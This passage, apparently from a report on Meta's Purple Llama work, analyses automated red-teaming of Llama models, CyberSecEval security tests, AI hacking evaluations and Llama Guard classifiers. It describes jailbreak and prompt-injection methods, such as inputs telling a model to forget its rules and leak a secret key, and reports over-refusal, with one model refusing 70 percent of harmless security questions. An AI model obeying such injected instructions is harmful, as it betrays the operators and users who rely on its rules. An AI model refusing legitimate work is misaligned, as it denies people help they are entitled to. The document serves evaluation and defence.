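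GOAT's 97 percent is a rate over ten attempts, written ASR@10. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a 20 percent chance per attempt and ten attempts, this gives

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89 percent

The same attack on the same model can thus produce a headline figure of 20 percent or 89 percent. A reader who saw the lower figure for one model and the higher for another might think the first was far safer, even if the two were equally safe.

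The formula can't reliably convert between the success rates for one attempt and ten, because it assumes that all goals are equally hard. Suppose an attack always works for 20 goals out of 100 and never for the other 80. Its success rate is 20 percent whether it gets one attempt at each goal or ten. Most real tests fall between these two extremes, so testers have to measure the ten-attempt rate by making ten attempts at each goal.

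Researchers don't agree on what an attempt is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports Crescendo's results as ASR@24, for three conversations of eight rounds each. In GOAT's results, an attempt is a whole conversation, so ASR@10 allows up to 50 messages to the target. The main results of Meta's three methods measure quite different things.

| Method | Target | Judge | Attempts | Attack success rate |
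|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | LLaMA 65B, retrained each round | Safety reward model | One answer per new prompt | 30% in round 1, 10% in round 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | About 20 tries per cell, best one kept | About 92% of cells |
| GOAT | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | Ten conversations of up to five turns | 97% of requests |

*MT-JailBench* (2026) tested five conversation methods with the same limited budget and checked their successes with several judges. Under these conditions, some methods that had looked strong in their original tests lost much of their advantage. Crescendo, one of the simpler methods, came first on three of four models, with success rates of 63.5 percent on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 45.9 percent on the 8-billion-parameter version. The comparison did not include GOAT, so the evidence that GOAT outperforms Crescendo still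 comes from Meta's own tests.

### Mistakes by the judge

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge might wrongly flag one safe answer in 100. If GOAT collects 50 answers for a request from a target that never gives an unsafe answer, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. The mistakes would probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower the figure, but a search for the worst answer still tends to pick up the judge's errors.

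Samvelyan and colleagues reduced this problem by using different judges for the search and for the final score. On a sample of 100 prompts and answers, GPT-4's judgments matched people's 81 percent of the time and Llama Guard's 78 percent, close to the 83 percent agreement between people. They considered this good enough to use the two models in place of human judges.

Despite good average agreement, evaluators differed widely elsewhere in the same paper. When Rainbow Teaming targeted the requests in JailbreakBench, that benchmark's own classifier counted 8 successful prompts out of 1,000, while Llama Guard counted 66. In a separate test on cyberattacks, the automatic judge rated every prompt successful against four models, but human experts judged between 80 and 94 percent successful, depending on the model.

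Judges can disagree without either being clearly wrong, because they may apply different standards. *The Plot Twist* (2025) compared GPT-4o and Llama Guard 4 as judges of the same attacks. GPT-4o counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the top severity score, while Llama Guard 4 counted any relevant unsafe content. The two mostly agreed, but GPT-4o gave lower success rates to attacks whose answers drifted from the original request. Llama Guard 4's stricter safety standard might suit someone worried about embarrassing output, while GPT-4o's would be more informative about whether an attacker got usable help.

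### Attacks the programs leave out

A program can write thousands of prompts and still cover only a narrow range of attacks. MART's attacker learns to imitate its handwritten examples, Rainbow Teaming fills only the categories its users chose, and GOAT uses seven techniques that were already known. Pavlova and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and wanted programs to test for known risks in bulk so that people could spend their time looking for new ones.

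In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, a study from Amazon, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier automated methods for covering only English or only single prompts. They found up to 195 percent more safety failures, or nearly three times as many, in conversations in other languages than with the usual single English prompts. This matters for Llama 4, which supports 12 languages.

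GOAT also imitates an ordinary user, who can only type messages and read the answers. This is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, but someone who downloads Llama also has the weights and can use them to calculate which strings of characters are most likely to make the model comply. Ge and colleagues tried attacks of this sort against MART's target model. The attacks drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost much of their effect once the target had more safety training, partly because the strings looked so unlike normal language. However, the researchers did not recalculate the strings for each new version of the target, as someone with the weights could.

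### What Meta published about Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said in its announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd*, that it had tested the models with both people and programs, including GOAT. Meta described GOAT as simulating "medium-skilled adversarial actors" over several turns. GOAT covered known risks and helped testers find weaknesses faster, while the human experts concentrated on newer kinds of attack. Pavlova and colleagues had proposed this division of labour six months earlier.

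The announcement has no attack success rate, no violation rate and no count of conversations or testers. Its refusal figures cover debated political and social topics, where Meta reported that refusals had fallen from 7 percent for Llama 3.3 to below 2 percent. Without GOAT's results, a developer can't tell how often its attacks worked, or whether they worked less often after Meta's last round of safety training.

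Meta published much more about Llama 3 than about Llama 4, including charts of Llama 3's violation and false refusal rates and a description of the attacks that worked. Even so, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives few details about automated attacks. Meta used conversations written by a program similar to PAIR, a method in which one model keeps revising a prompt until another complies, but it did not report how often these attacks succeeded. For Llama 4, the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no research paper, only a web page with a general introduction.

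Meta published a model card, a technical summary that accompanies the weights. In its *Meta Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University centre that scores AI companies on disclosure, quotes the card's account of the most serious risks. Meta had tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological and similar weapons or with cyberattacks, and had also tested for child safety risks. It concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. Stanford CRFM gave Meta credit for naming the risks, but none for disclosing the results of its risk tests, the code and prompts needed to repeat them, the identity of any outside evaluators, or the effect of safety training. The card did give exact scores on more than a dozen ability benchmarks.

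Outsiders can fill some of the gap because the weights are public. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports an 85 percent success rate across 674 automated attacks on Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two released models. Crescendo succeeded every time, with an average of 9.4 trials per goal. A method that searches through branching versions of a prompt succeeded 96 percent of the time but needed an average of 25.4 trials. Because the 85 percent figure combines methods with very different numbers of trials, it is a poor estimate of how often a single attempt would succeed. Still, someone with ordinary tools and some patience could get past the model's built-in refusals on most of the goals tested.

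Meta itself reported a much lower figure. In *FERRET*, Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) ran GOAT on Llama 4 Maverick, the larger model, as a baseline for a newer method that also uses images and looks for promising ways to open a conversation. GOAT succeeded in 18.1 percent of conversations and the new method in 21.7 percent, as judged by Llama Guard. Both methods succeeded more often against Maverick than against GPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku, two older hosted models.

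GOAT's 97 percent on Llama 3.1 and the 18.1 percent on Llama 4 don't show how much safer Llama 4 is, if it is safer at all. The 18.1 percent is a rate for single conversations of three turns, and over ten independent conversations with equally hard goals it would come to about 86 percent. The two tests also used different judges and goals, and the newer one added images. Anyone could download both models and run the same test on them, but they would have to write their own version of GOAT's attacks, because Pavlova and colleagues withheld the exact definitions to avoid helping malicious users.

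## CyberSecEval: measuring security risks

Meta withheld GOAT's exact attack definitions, but it published nearly everything in CyberSecEval, the set of security tests it launched with Purple Llama in December 2023. Anyone can run the automated tests on Llama or on another company's model. Some tests measure whether a model would help someone attack other people's computers, and others measure the risk that building on the model will make a developer's own software less secure. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests that ask models for malicious code, describes CyberSecEval as the longest-running suite of cybersecurity tests for language models. Each version added tests and kept the older ones.

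| Version | Date | Tests added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | Insecure code suggestions; help with cyberattacks |
| 2 | April 2024 | Prompt injection; abuse of code interpreters; exploiting flaws in programs; false refusals |
| 3 | July 2024 | Spear-phishing; autonomous attacks; a study of people attacking with a model's help |
| 4 | April to September 2025 | AutoPatchBench, on repairing flaws; CyberSOCEval, on analysing attacks |

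### Insecure code suggestions

Programmers accept a good deal of the code that models suggest, and may accept the security mistakes in it too. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, measured how often models make such mistakes. They wrote the Insecure Code Detector, a program with 189 rules that search code for risky patterns. One such pattern in the language C is a command that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space reserved for it. The rules cover 50 kinds of insecure practice in eight programming languages. The test has three steps:

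1. The detector finds insecure lines in existing open-source code.
2. The model under test either continues the ten lines that came before the insecure one, or writes code from an English instruction that another model has derived from the original.
3. The detector checks the new code.

The score is a pass rate:

pass rate = answers in which the detector finds no insecure practice ÷ all answers

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. (Code Llama is Meta's version of Llama for programming.) On average, 30 percent of the answers were insecure. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, the best at programming of the models tested, passed 75 percent of the time. Models that were better at programming generally did worse on security, perhaps because a model that learns more from existing code also learns more of the insecure practices in it. A model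 can pass by writing useless code, so as a rough check on quality, the researchers also reported how closely each answer resembled the original code.

The same tests gave similar results for Llama 3 in July 2024. The 405-billion-parameter model wrote insecure code in 31 percent of the continuation tests and 39 percent of the instruction tests, compared with 30 and 35 percent for GPT-4 Turbo.

How far can fixed rules judge code? Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand to find out. The detector's precision was 96 percent, meaning that 96 percent of the answers it flagged really were insecure. Its recall was 79 percent, so it missed about a fifth of the insecure answers. If those rates hold for the whole test, they can be used to correct the average:

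30 percent × 0.96 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 36 percent

Even the corrected figure covers only fairly obvious mistakes, because a flaw that depends on how several parts of a program interact has no simple pattern for the detector to match. The test cases also come from code that the detector flagged, so a weakness without a rule never enters the test. However, every prompt is based on code where a human programmer had already written something insecure, so the rate of insecure code in ordinary programming may well be lower.

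### Requests for help with an attack

For the other half of version 1, security engineers wrote sentence fragments. Each prompt joins an opening, a context and a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A Llama chat model then reworded the combinations to add variety. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories, such as scanning a network or hiding from security software.

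The model under test answers every prompt three times. A program first looks for refusals by their wording. If it finds none, one Llama model explains how the answer might help an attacker, and a Code Llama model decides whether the answer is malicious. The score is the share of all answers judged malicious. On 465 answers that the researchers also checked by hand, this method had 94 percent precision and 84 percent recall. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* points out that the researchers did not report how often human raters agreed, so it is hard to know how reliable the hand labels were.

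The models complied with about 52 percent of the requests in 2023 and an average of 28 percent in the version 2 tests in March and April 2024. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) took the drop as a sign that the industry was paying more attention to the problem. The group of models changed between the tests, so the two averages do not show how much any one model improved.

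A lower score is also ambiguous, because a model may be refusing legitimate requests. Some prompts open with "As a security tester", and people who defend a network routinely scan it for open connections. To catch models that refused anything to do with security, version 2 added harmless questions that resemble attack requests and measured the false refusal rate on them. Several models refused fewer than 15 percent, while the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama refused 70 percent. That model had seemed much safer than earlier Code Llama models on the attack prompts, but some of the improvement probably came from refusing indiscriminately.

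### Prompt injection and code interpreters

Each prompt injection test in version 2 has three parts. The system prompt sets a rule, such as not revealing a secret key. The input is designed to make the model break that rule, for example by telling it to forget its instructions. A judge model then answers a narrow question about the result, such as whether the key appears in the response. Either the user types the attack or it is contained in outside material, such as a CV the user has asked the model to assess.

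The 251 cases cover 15 techniques, and basic attacks often worked on every model. The exact range is less certain, because the published figures conflict:

- The paper's abstract gives success rates of 26 to 41 percent.
- Its results section has averages from 17.1 percent upward.
- Its conclusion gives 13 to 47 percent, the same range that its introduction gives for a different test.
- Meta's web page for *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) gives 25 to 50 percent.

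In July 2024 Meta reported a rate of 22 percent for Llama 3 405B, similar to other companies' models. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that training alone had not solved the problem and that developers needed further protection around the model. Meta later supplied this protection as separate filters.

The other new risk came from code interpreters, which let a model run the programs it writes. An attacker might use one to break out of the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the code runs, or to attack other machines from there. Version 2 has 500 prompts asking for five kinds of abuse. A judge model reads the resulting code, but nobody runs it, so the test is safe and takes few resources. However, a model can fail by writing malicious code that wouldn't work. On average, the models tested in version 2 complied with 35 percent of these requests.

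All these tests send a single prompt and stop, unlike Meta's red team or a real attacker. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) lists the absence of jailbreaks and repeated attacks among its limitations. The scores help compare two models under the same weak attacks, but they probably understate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Finding and exploiting flaws

Version 2 also tested whether models could exploit flaws in programs. Models might have remembered solutions to well-known flaws from their training, so Bhatt and colleagues had a generator write most of the test programs at random. Each was about 100 lines long and contained a planted flaw. The generator also produced a working solution, which proved that the task was possible.

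In a buffer overflow test, for example, the program reserves a fixed amount of memory for the user's input and stores a number next to that memory. Input that is too long overwrites the number. The model gets half a point for changing the number at all and a full point if the new value falls in a required range. Other tests involve different memory errors, puzzles about which text a program will accept, and SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes a command to a database.

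Most models scored zero on SQL injection and on buffer overflows. GPT-4 Turbo did best on SQL injection, at 20 percent. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state "aren't likely to disrupt" attack and defence.

### What Naptime changed

Two months later, in June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) got far better results on the same tests. They work at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws. They noticed that Meta's prompt gave the model the whole program and required an immediate answer in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning. A human expert would run the program, see what happened and correct the mistake.

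Their system, Naptime, lets a model work in much the same way. The model can look up parts of the code, run Python scripts for calculations, and use a debugger to watch what the program does with a particular input. When it reports success, the system checks automatically whether the attack worked. Each attempt can have up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task, which makes it possible to separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of better tools. These are the buffer overflow scores, where 1.00 is perfect:

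| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Naptime improved GPT-4 Turbo's score much more than extra attempts did. All the model's successes with Meta's prompt were half-point solutions, so Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools, which are hard for a weaker model to use reliably. Meta's prompt never mentioned that the task was to exploit a flaw, and adding one sentence saying so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

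On the more advanced memory tests, the best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76. Some of that gain came from a defect in the benchmark that let models crash a number of the programs with an unexpected character, which was much easier than triggering the flaw Meta had planted. With this shortcut removed, the best score in the main comparison was 0.58. A more sensitive crash detector also doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single attempt with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32, without any change in the model's hacking ability.

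Meta tested one way of using these models, then drew a conclusion about the models themselves. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but a model that fails may also have it if the tester didn't bring it out. Trying to bring out an ability, through prompts, tools and further training, is called elicitation. A finding that a model can't do something is only as strong as the elicitation behind it. This matters especially for open weights, because people can keep building better tools for a downloaded model for years after Meta's tests have ended.

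Naptime did not show that the models of 2024 were dangerous hackers, either. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that every test program contained a flaw and took its input in the same simple way, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. Their project later became Big Sleep, which found a real flaw in a widely used open-source program. In a passage of *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quoted by Hasnain, the team still thought that a fuzzer made for that program would probably be at least as effective. A fuzzer is a conventional tool that feeds a program semi-random input until something breaks.

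In CyberSecEval 3, Wan and colleagues acknowledged the gains of up to twentyfold that Project Zero had reported for Naptime a month earlier. They still ran the exploitation tests with plain prompts and left better tools for future work. Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22 percent under these conditions, but that is little evidence of how either model would have done with a debugger.

### Phishing and autonomous attacks

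In spear-phishing, an attacker writes to a particular person and tries to trick them into opening a malicious file or giving away secrets. CyberSecEval 3 has a model play the attacker in a conversation with another model, which plays the victim. The victim gets a randomly generated profile with a job, interests and a cultural background. To measure what Llama 3 could do rather than what it would refuse, Meta used a variant trained for helpfulness but not for safety.

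A judge model scored 250 conversations for each attacker. Four people also rated ten cases per model on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model was which. Their average ratings were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for Llama 3 405B and 1.53 for the open model Mixtral 8x22B. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings. That makes the judge a fair substitute for human raters, but it doesn't show that real people would fall for the messages. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to add to the risk from models already available.

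In the autonomous tests, a model had 100 turns per run to attack a Windows server by typing commands on a Linux machine and reading the output. It started with a list of five leaked logins, one of which worked. Meta split 85 runs among Llama 3 405B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 72B. The models were good at scanning the network and sometimes recognised a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed. None completed any high-risk steps, such as encrypting files for ransom.

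Wan and colleagues judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low, but they tested only one simple agent without advanced prompting. They warned that skilled users might do better with fine-tuning or a more elaborate system. Given Naptime's results, that warning deserved as much attention as the low-risk finding.

### The study with human participants

Most attackers in 2024 were people, so Meta also measured uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Sixty-two Meta employees completed the study. Half were experts who had attacked systems professionally or in competitions. The other half, classed as novices, had technical backgrounds but no such experience.

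Each participant had an hour to try to take over each of two practice machines on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service. In the first hour they could use a search engine, and in the second they could also ask an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B through a chat window. Half of each group started with one machine and half with the other, in case one was easier.

Meta divided each attack into four phases: finding the services running on the machine, identifying a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports using their command logs.

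The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22 percent. They were also about nine minutes faster on average for phases they reached both times. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time.

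Participants' opinions of the model were more favourable than their results. Twenty-two novices and 17 experts thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with it. Novices also reported less mental effort, the only statistically significant survey result.

Meta reported no significant uplift, and a reader could easily take that to mean no uplift. A rough calculation gives an idea of how large an effect could have gone unnoticed. If the novices' two totals were independent counts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between them would be

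exp(ln(39/32) ± 1.96 × √(1/39 + 1/32)) ≈ 0.76 to 1.95

The data are thus compatible with a model that cut novices' progress by about a quarter or one that nearly doubled it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise of 22 percent, Meta would have needed around 350 novices instead of 31. These figures are approximate because phases completed by the same person aren't independent. Wan and colleagues said that the study could detect only large effects.

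Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first may have made it look more useful. When a session overran, the second hour was also more rushed, which would have made the model look less useful. One participant waited for the model to finish long answers because observers might want to see them. If half the participants had used the model first, Meta could have separated the model's effect from that of the order, which a larger sample alone would not have allowed.

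The conditions were also narrow. Both machines were among the easiest on the site, and a model might be more or less useful against a harder target. Participants had at most an hour to learn to use the model, which could not run commands itself. The study is reasonable evidence that Llama 3 405B did not turn novices into competent hackers within an hour, but it doesn't establish what criminals could do with the weights over several months.

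### Measuring defence

Version 4 turned to work that helps defenders. Its first part, AutoPatchBench, tests whether AI can repair flaws that fuzzers have found. Meta (2025) chose 136 real flaws in C and C++ programs for which developers had already written a correct fix. AutoPatchBench first checks that the repaired program no longer crashes on the original input. Because a model can pass this check by removing a useful function or blocking that input, the benchmark then fuzzes the repaired program again and compares its internal state with that of the developers' version as both run on the same inputs.

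Meta tried several models on a simpler set of 113 flaws. Each model stopped the crash for about 60 percent of them, but repaired only 5 to 11 percent well enough to pass every check. Security experts then reviewed the repairs by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the second round of fuzzing.

| Stage, for Llama 4 Maverick | Number | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the simpler set | 113 | 100% |
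| Program builds and the original crash is gone | 73 | 65% |
| Ten more minutes of fuzzing find no crash | 44 | 39% |
| Program behaves like the developers' version | 12 | 11% |
| Experts accept the repair | 5 | 4% |

The automatic comparison accepted all five good repairs and seven bad ones, a precision of 41.7 percent. It is therefore a good way to reject bad repairs, but those it accepts still need review before they are installed. The low success rate is partly due to Meta's basic repair program, which could change only one function at a time.

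Later work supports the stricter checks. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that testing only for the original crash inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average, and that AI agents often reproduced developers' published fixes from memory. Agents could do the same on AutoPatchBench, because its flaws and their fixes were public before Meta collected them. Meta had avoided this problem in CyberSecEval 2 by generating new programs, but those programs were very small.

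The second part, CyberSOCEval, came out in September 2025. Meta built it with the security company CrowdStrike to test models on the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses 609 questions about records of malicious software running in a sandbox and 588 about published reports on attackers. A question may have several right answers, and the model scores only if it selects all of them and no wrong ones.

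Models answered 23 to 34 percent of the malware questions correctly and 43 to 53 percent of the questions on reports. Random guessing would score below 2 percent on either set. Models trained to reason at length did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and programming. The researchers suspected that this training had included too little security work. Llama models helped write the questions, which could favour Llama in the results, although human experts checked every question. The researchers also advised against using the scores to predict how a model would perform in a particular company.

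A suite like this needs upkeep because its code can contain mistakes. A Microsoft team found a bug in the malware test, and Meta corrected it and updated the results in October 2025. By November 6, the date of the revised paper, GPT-5 and other new models were already out, but Deason and colleagues had not tested them. It is unclear whether Meta has maintained the suite since then.

### The UK test of December 2026

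Wan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that finding flaws in real software required multi-step reasoning with analysis tools, which was "beyond the current capabilities of LLMs". That is no longer true of the leading models. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model solved all of its challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

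On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from a much harder test. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, had been through a security review and contained no deliberate way in, so models had to find their own, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

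The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). In Meta's runs two years earlier, the models started with a working password for a single server and never got an exploit to work.

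The UK network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's results do not show what any Llama or Muse model could do, since the institute tested neither, but they do make Meta's 2024 findings a poor guide to the risk from any developer's new model.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so its results don't describe the service that OpenAI offers the public. Testing without safeguards is more realistic for a model with open weights, because its users can remove the safeguards themselves.

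## Llama Guard: checking prompts and answers with a second model

Llama Guard, the safeguard classifier in Purple Llama, is one filter that developers can add to a downloaded model. It can check the user's prompt before the main model answers, the answer before the user reads it, or both. It blocks some harmful answers that Llama's safety training failed to prevent, but also some harmless ones.

Several companies already offered tools for moderating online comments. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Llama Guard* why these were poorly suited to chatbots. Each tool enforced one fixed policy, and developers could use it only through an API, so they couldn't retrain it for their own product. The tools also applied the same rules to users' prompts and models' answers, although users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it.

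### How it reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is itself a language model. The first version is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned to read a prompt with four parts:

1. a numbered list of harm categories, with descriptions of what is and isn't acceptable
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
3. the conversation
4. the format for the verdict

Llama Guard writes "safe", or it writes "unsafe" and lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under the criminal planning category.

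To check a prompt, the developer leaves the answer out of the conversation, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. To check an answer, the developer includes the prompt as context, because an answer such as "mix them in equal parts" could be about paint or explosives.

A language model gives every candidate for the next word a probability, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would block fewer harmless messages but miss more harmful ones.

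A score of 0.9 does not mean that a message has a 90 percent chance of being harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine classifiers of this type and found that they tended to be overconfident and to give badly distorted scores under jailbreak attacks. A developer should therefore test several thresholds on labelled messages. Some software makes this harder by discarding the score. Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, has a wrapper for the classifier that returns only the verdict and the categories, according to its *Llama Guard* documentation page.

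### Changing the list of harms

Because the categories are ordinary text in the prompt, a developer can delete, reword or add one without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues trained the first version to judge a conversation only by the categories listed in its prompt. In some training examples, they removed categories that the conversation did not violate. In others, they removed the categories that it did violate and changed the correct verdict to "safe".

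Meta's researchers tested how well Llama Guard adapts to a different policy, using prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when also given descriptions and a few examples of each category. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856.

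Llama Guard can also be retrained. When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned it on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, it needed only a fifth of the training data to do about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it.

Meta's documentation provides a template for editing Llama Guard's list of categories and their descriptions. This contradicts *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark whose comparison of safety classifiers lists all Llama Guard versions as lacking custom categories. However, a new category may not work as well as those the model learned in training. Some newer classifiers rely on developers to write the whole policy. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI's open-weight classifier, has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply one to test the model.

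### Four versions

Meta has rebuilt Llama Guard for each generation of Llama.

| Version | Year | Starting model | Parameters | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | Six harm categories; English text |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | Newer model; move to MLCommons's categories |
| 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 14 categories; eight languages; search and code tools |
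| 3, small | 2024 | Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Can run on small devices |
| 3 Vision | 2024 | Llama 3.2 Vision | 11 billion | Prompts with one image |
| 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | Text and several images in one model |

Llama Guard's original six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta wrote this list itself because the industry had no standard one. The lack of a standard also made classifiers hard to compare, since each does best on a test that follows its own policy.

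In 2024 Meta adopted a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, the industry group that had joined Purple Llama as a partner. Meta hoped that others would do the same, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. The list comes from *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024):

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as nerve gas
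- hate, sexual content, and suicide and self-harm
- defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- specialised advice and elections

Llama Guard 3 added a fourteenth category for abuse of code interpreters. It also removed the separate categories for guns and drugs and listed them as examples of non-violent crime, alongside fraud and hacking. A licensed pharmacy that wants its chatbot to discuss controlled drugs therefore has to rewrite that category's description, because deleting the category would also stop the checks for fraud.

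MLCommons has since changed its own list. *AILuminate* (2025), the first full version of its benchmark, has 12 categories and treats election information as a kind of specialised advice. Llama Guard 4 still has a separate category for elections, so their results by category don't match exactly.

#### Training data

For the first version, Meta took opening prompts from a public set of conversations collected by Anthropic, another AI company. An internal Llama model wrote answers, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers. Meta used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. Nearly 4,000 of the prompts were about criminal planning but only 89 were about self-harm, so the test set would have had about two dozen self-harm prompts.

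For version 3, Meta added conversations in other languages and examples of tool use. To reduce false alarms, it also added harmless prompts that language models were likely to refuse. Llama 3 labelled many of the answers. Prompts were much harder than answers for both people and models to label, and people did slightly better on them, especially on borderline ones.

Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on 22,500 prompts with images and about 40,000 examples with answers (Chi, Karn and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, 2024). It used jailbreaks to get enough harmful answers from its own models. Meta also broadened the privacy category, so that if a user asks who is in a photograph of a real person, any attempt to name them counts as unsafe, even if the name is wrong.

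Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout. Each layer of Scout has one component that processes every piece of text and sixteen others that split the work. Meta deleted the sixteen, then fine-tuned the rest on the Llama Guard 3 data plus new multilingual and multi-image data, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Llama Guard 4 accepts text in several languages, but Meta's documentation recommends English for prompts that include an image.

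### Accuracy on Meta's own tests

Most of the results use three measures. The detection rate is another name for recall, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags by mistake. F1 combines recall with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In its test, the first version flagged 87 percent of the unsafe answers, and 90 percent of the answers it flagged were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe answers as the full dataset, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 11 percent. Meta reports the false positive rate directly for later versions.

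| Classifier | Material checked | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | English prompts | 94.3% | 5.7% | 0.947 |
| Llama Guard 3 | English answers | 93.1% | 4.0% | 0.939 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answers in other languages | 80.5% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answers involving tools | 88.4% | 17.6% | 0.825 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompts with an image | 62.3% | 5.2% | 0.733 |
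| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Answers about an image | 91.6% | 1.6% | 0.938 |
| Llama Guard 4 | English answers | 69% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Answers in other languages | 43% | 3% | 0.51 |

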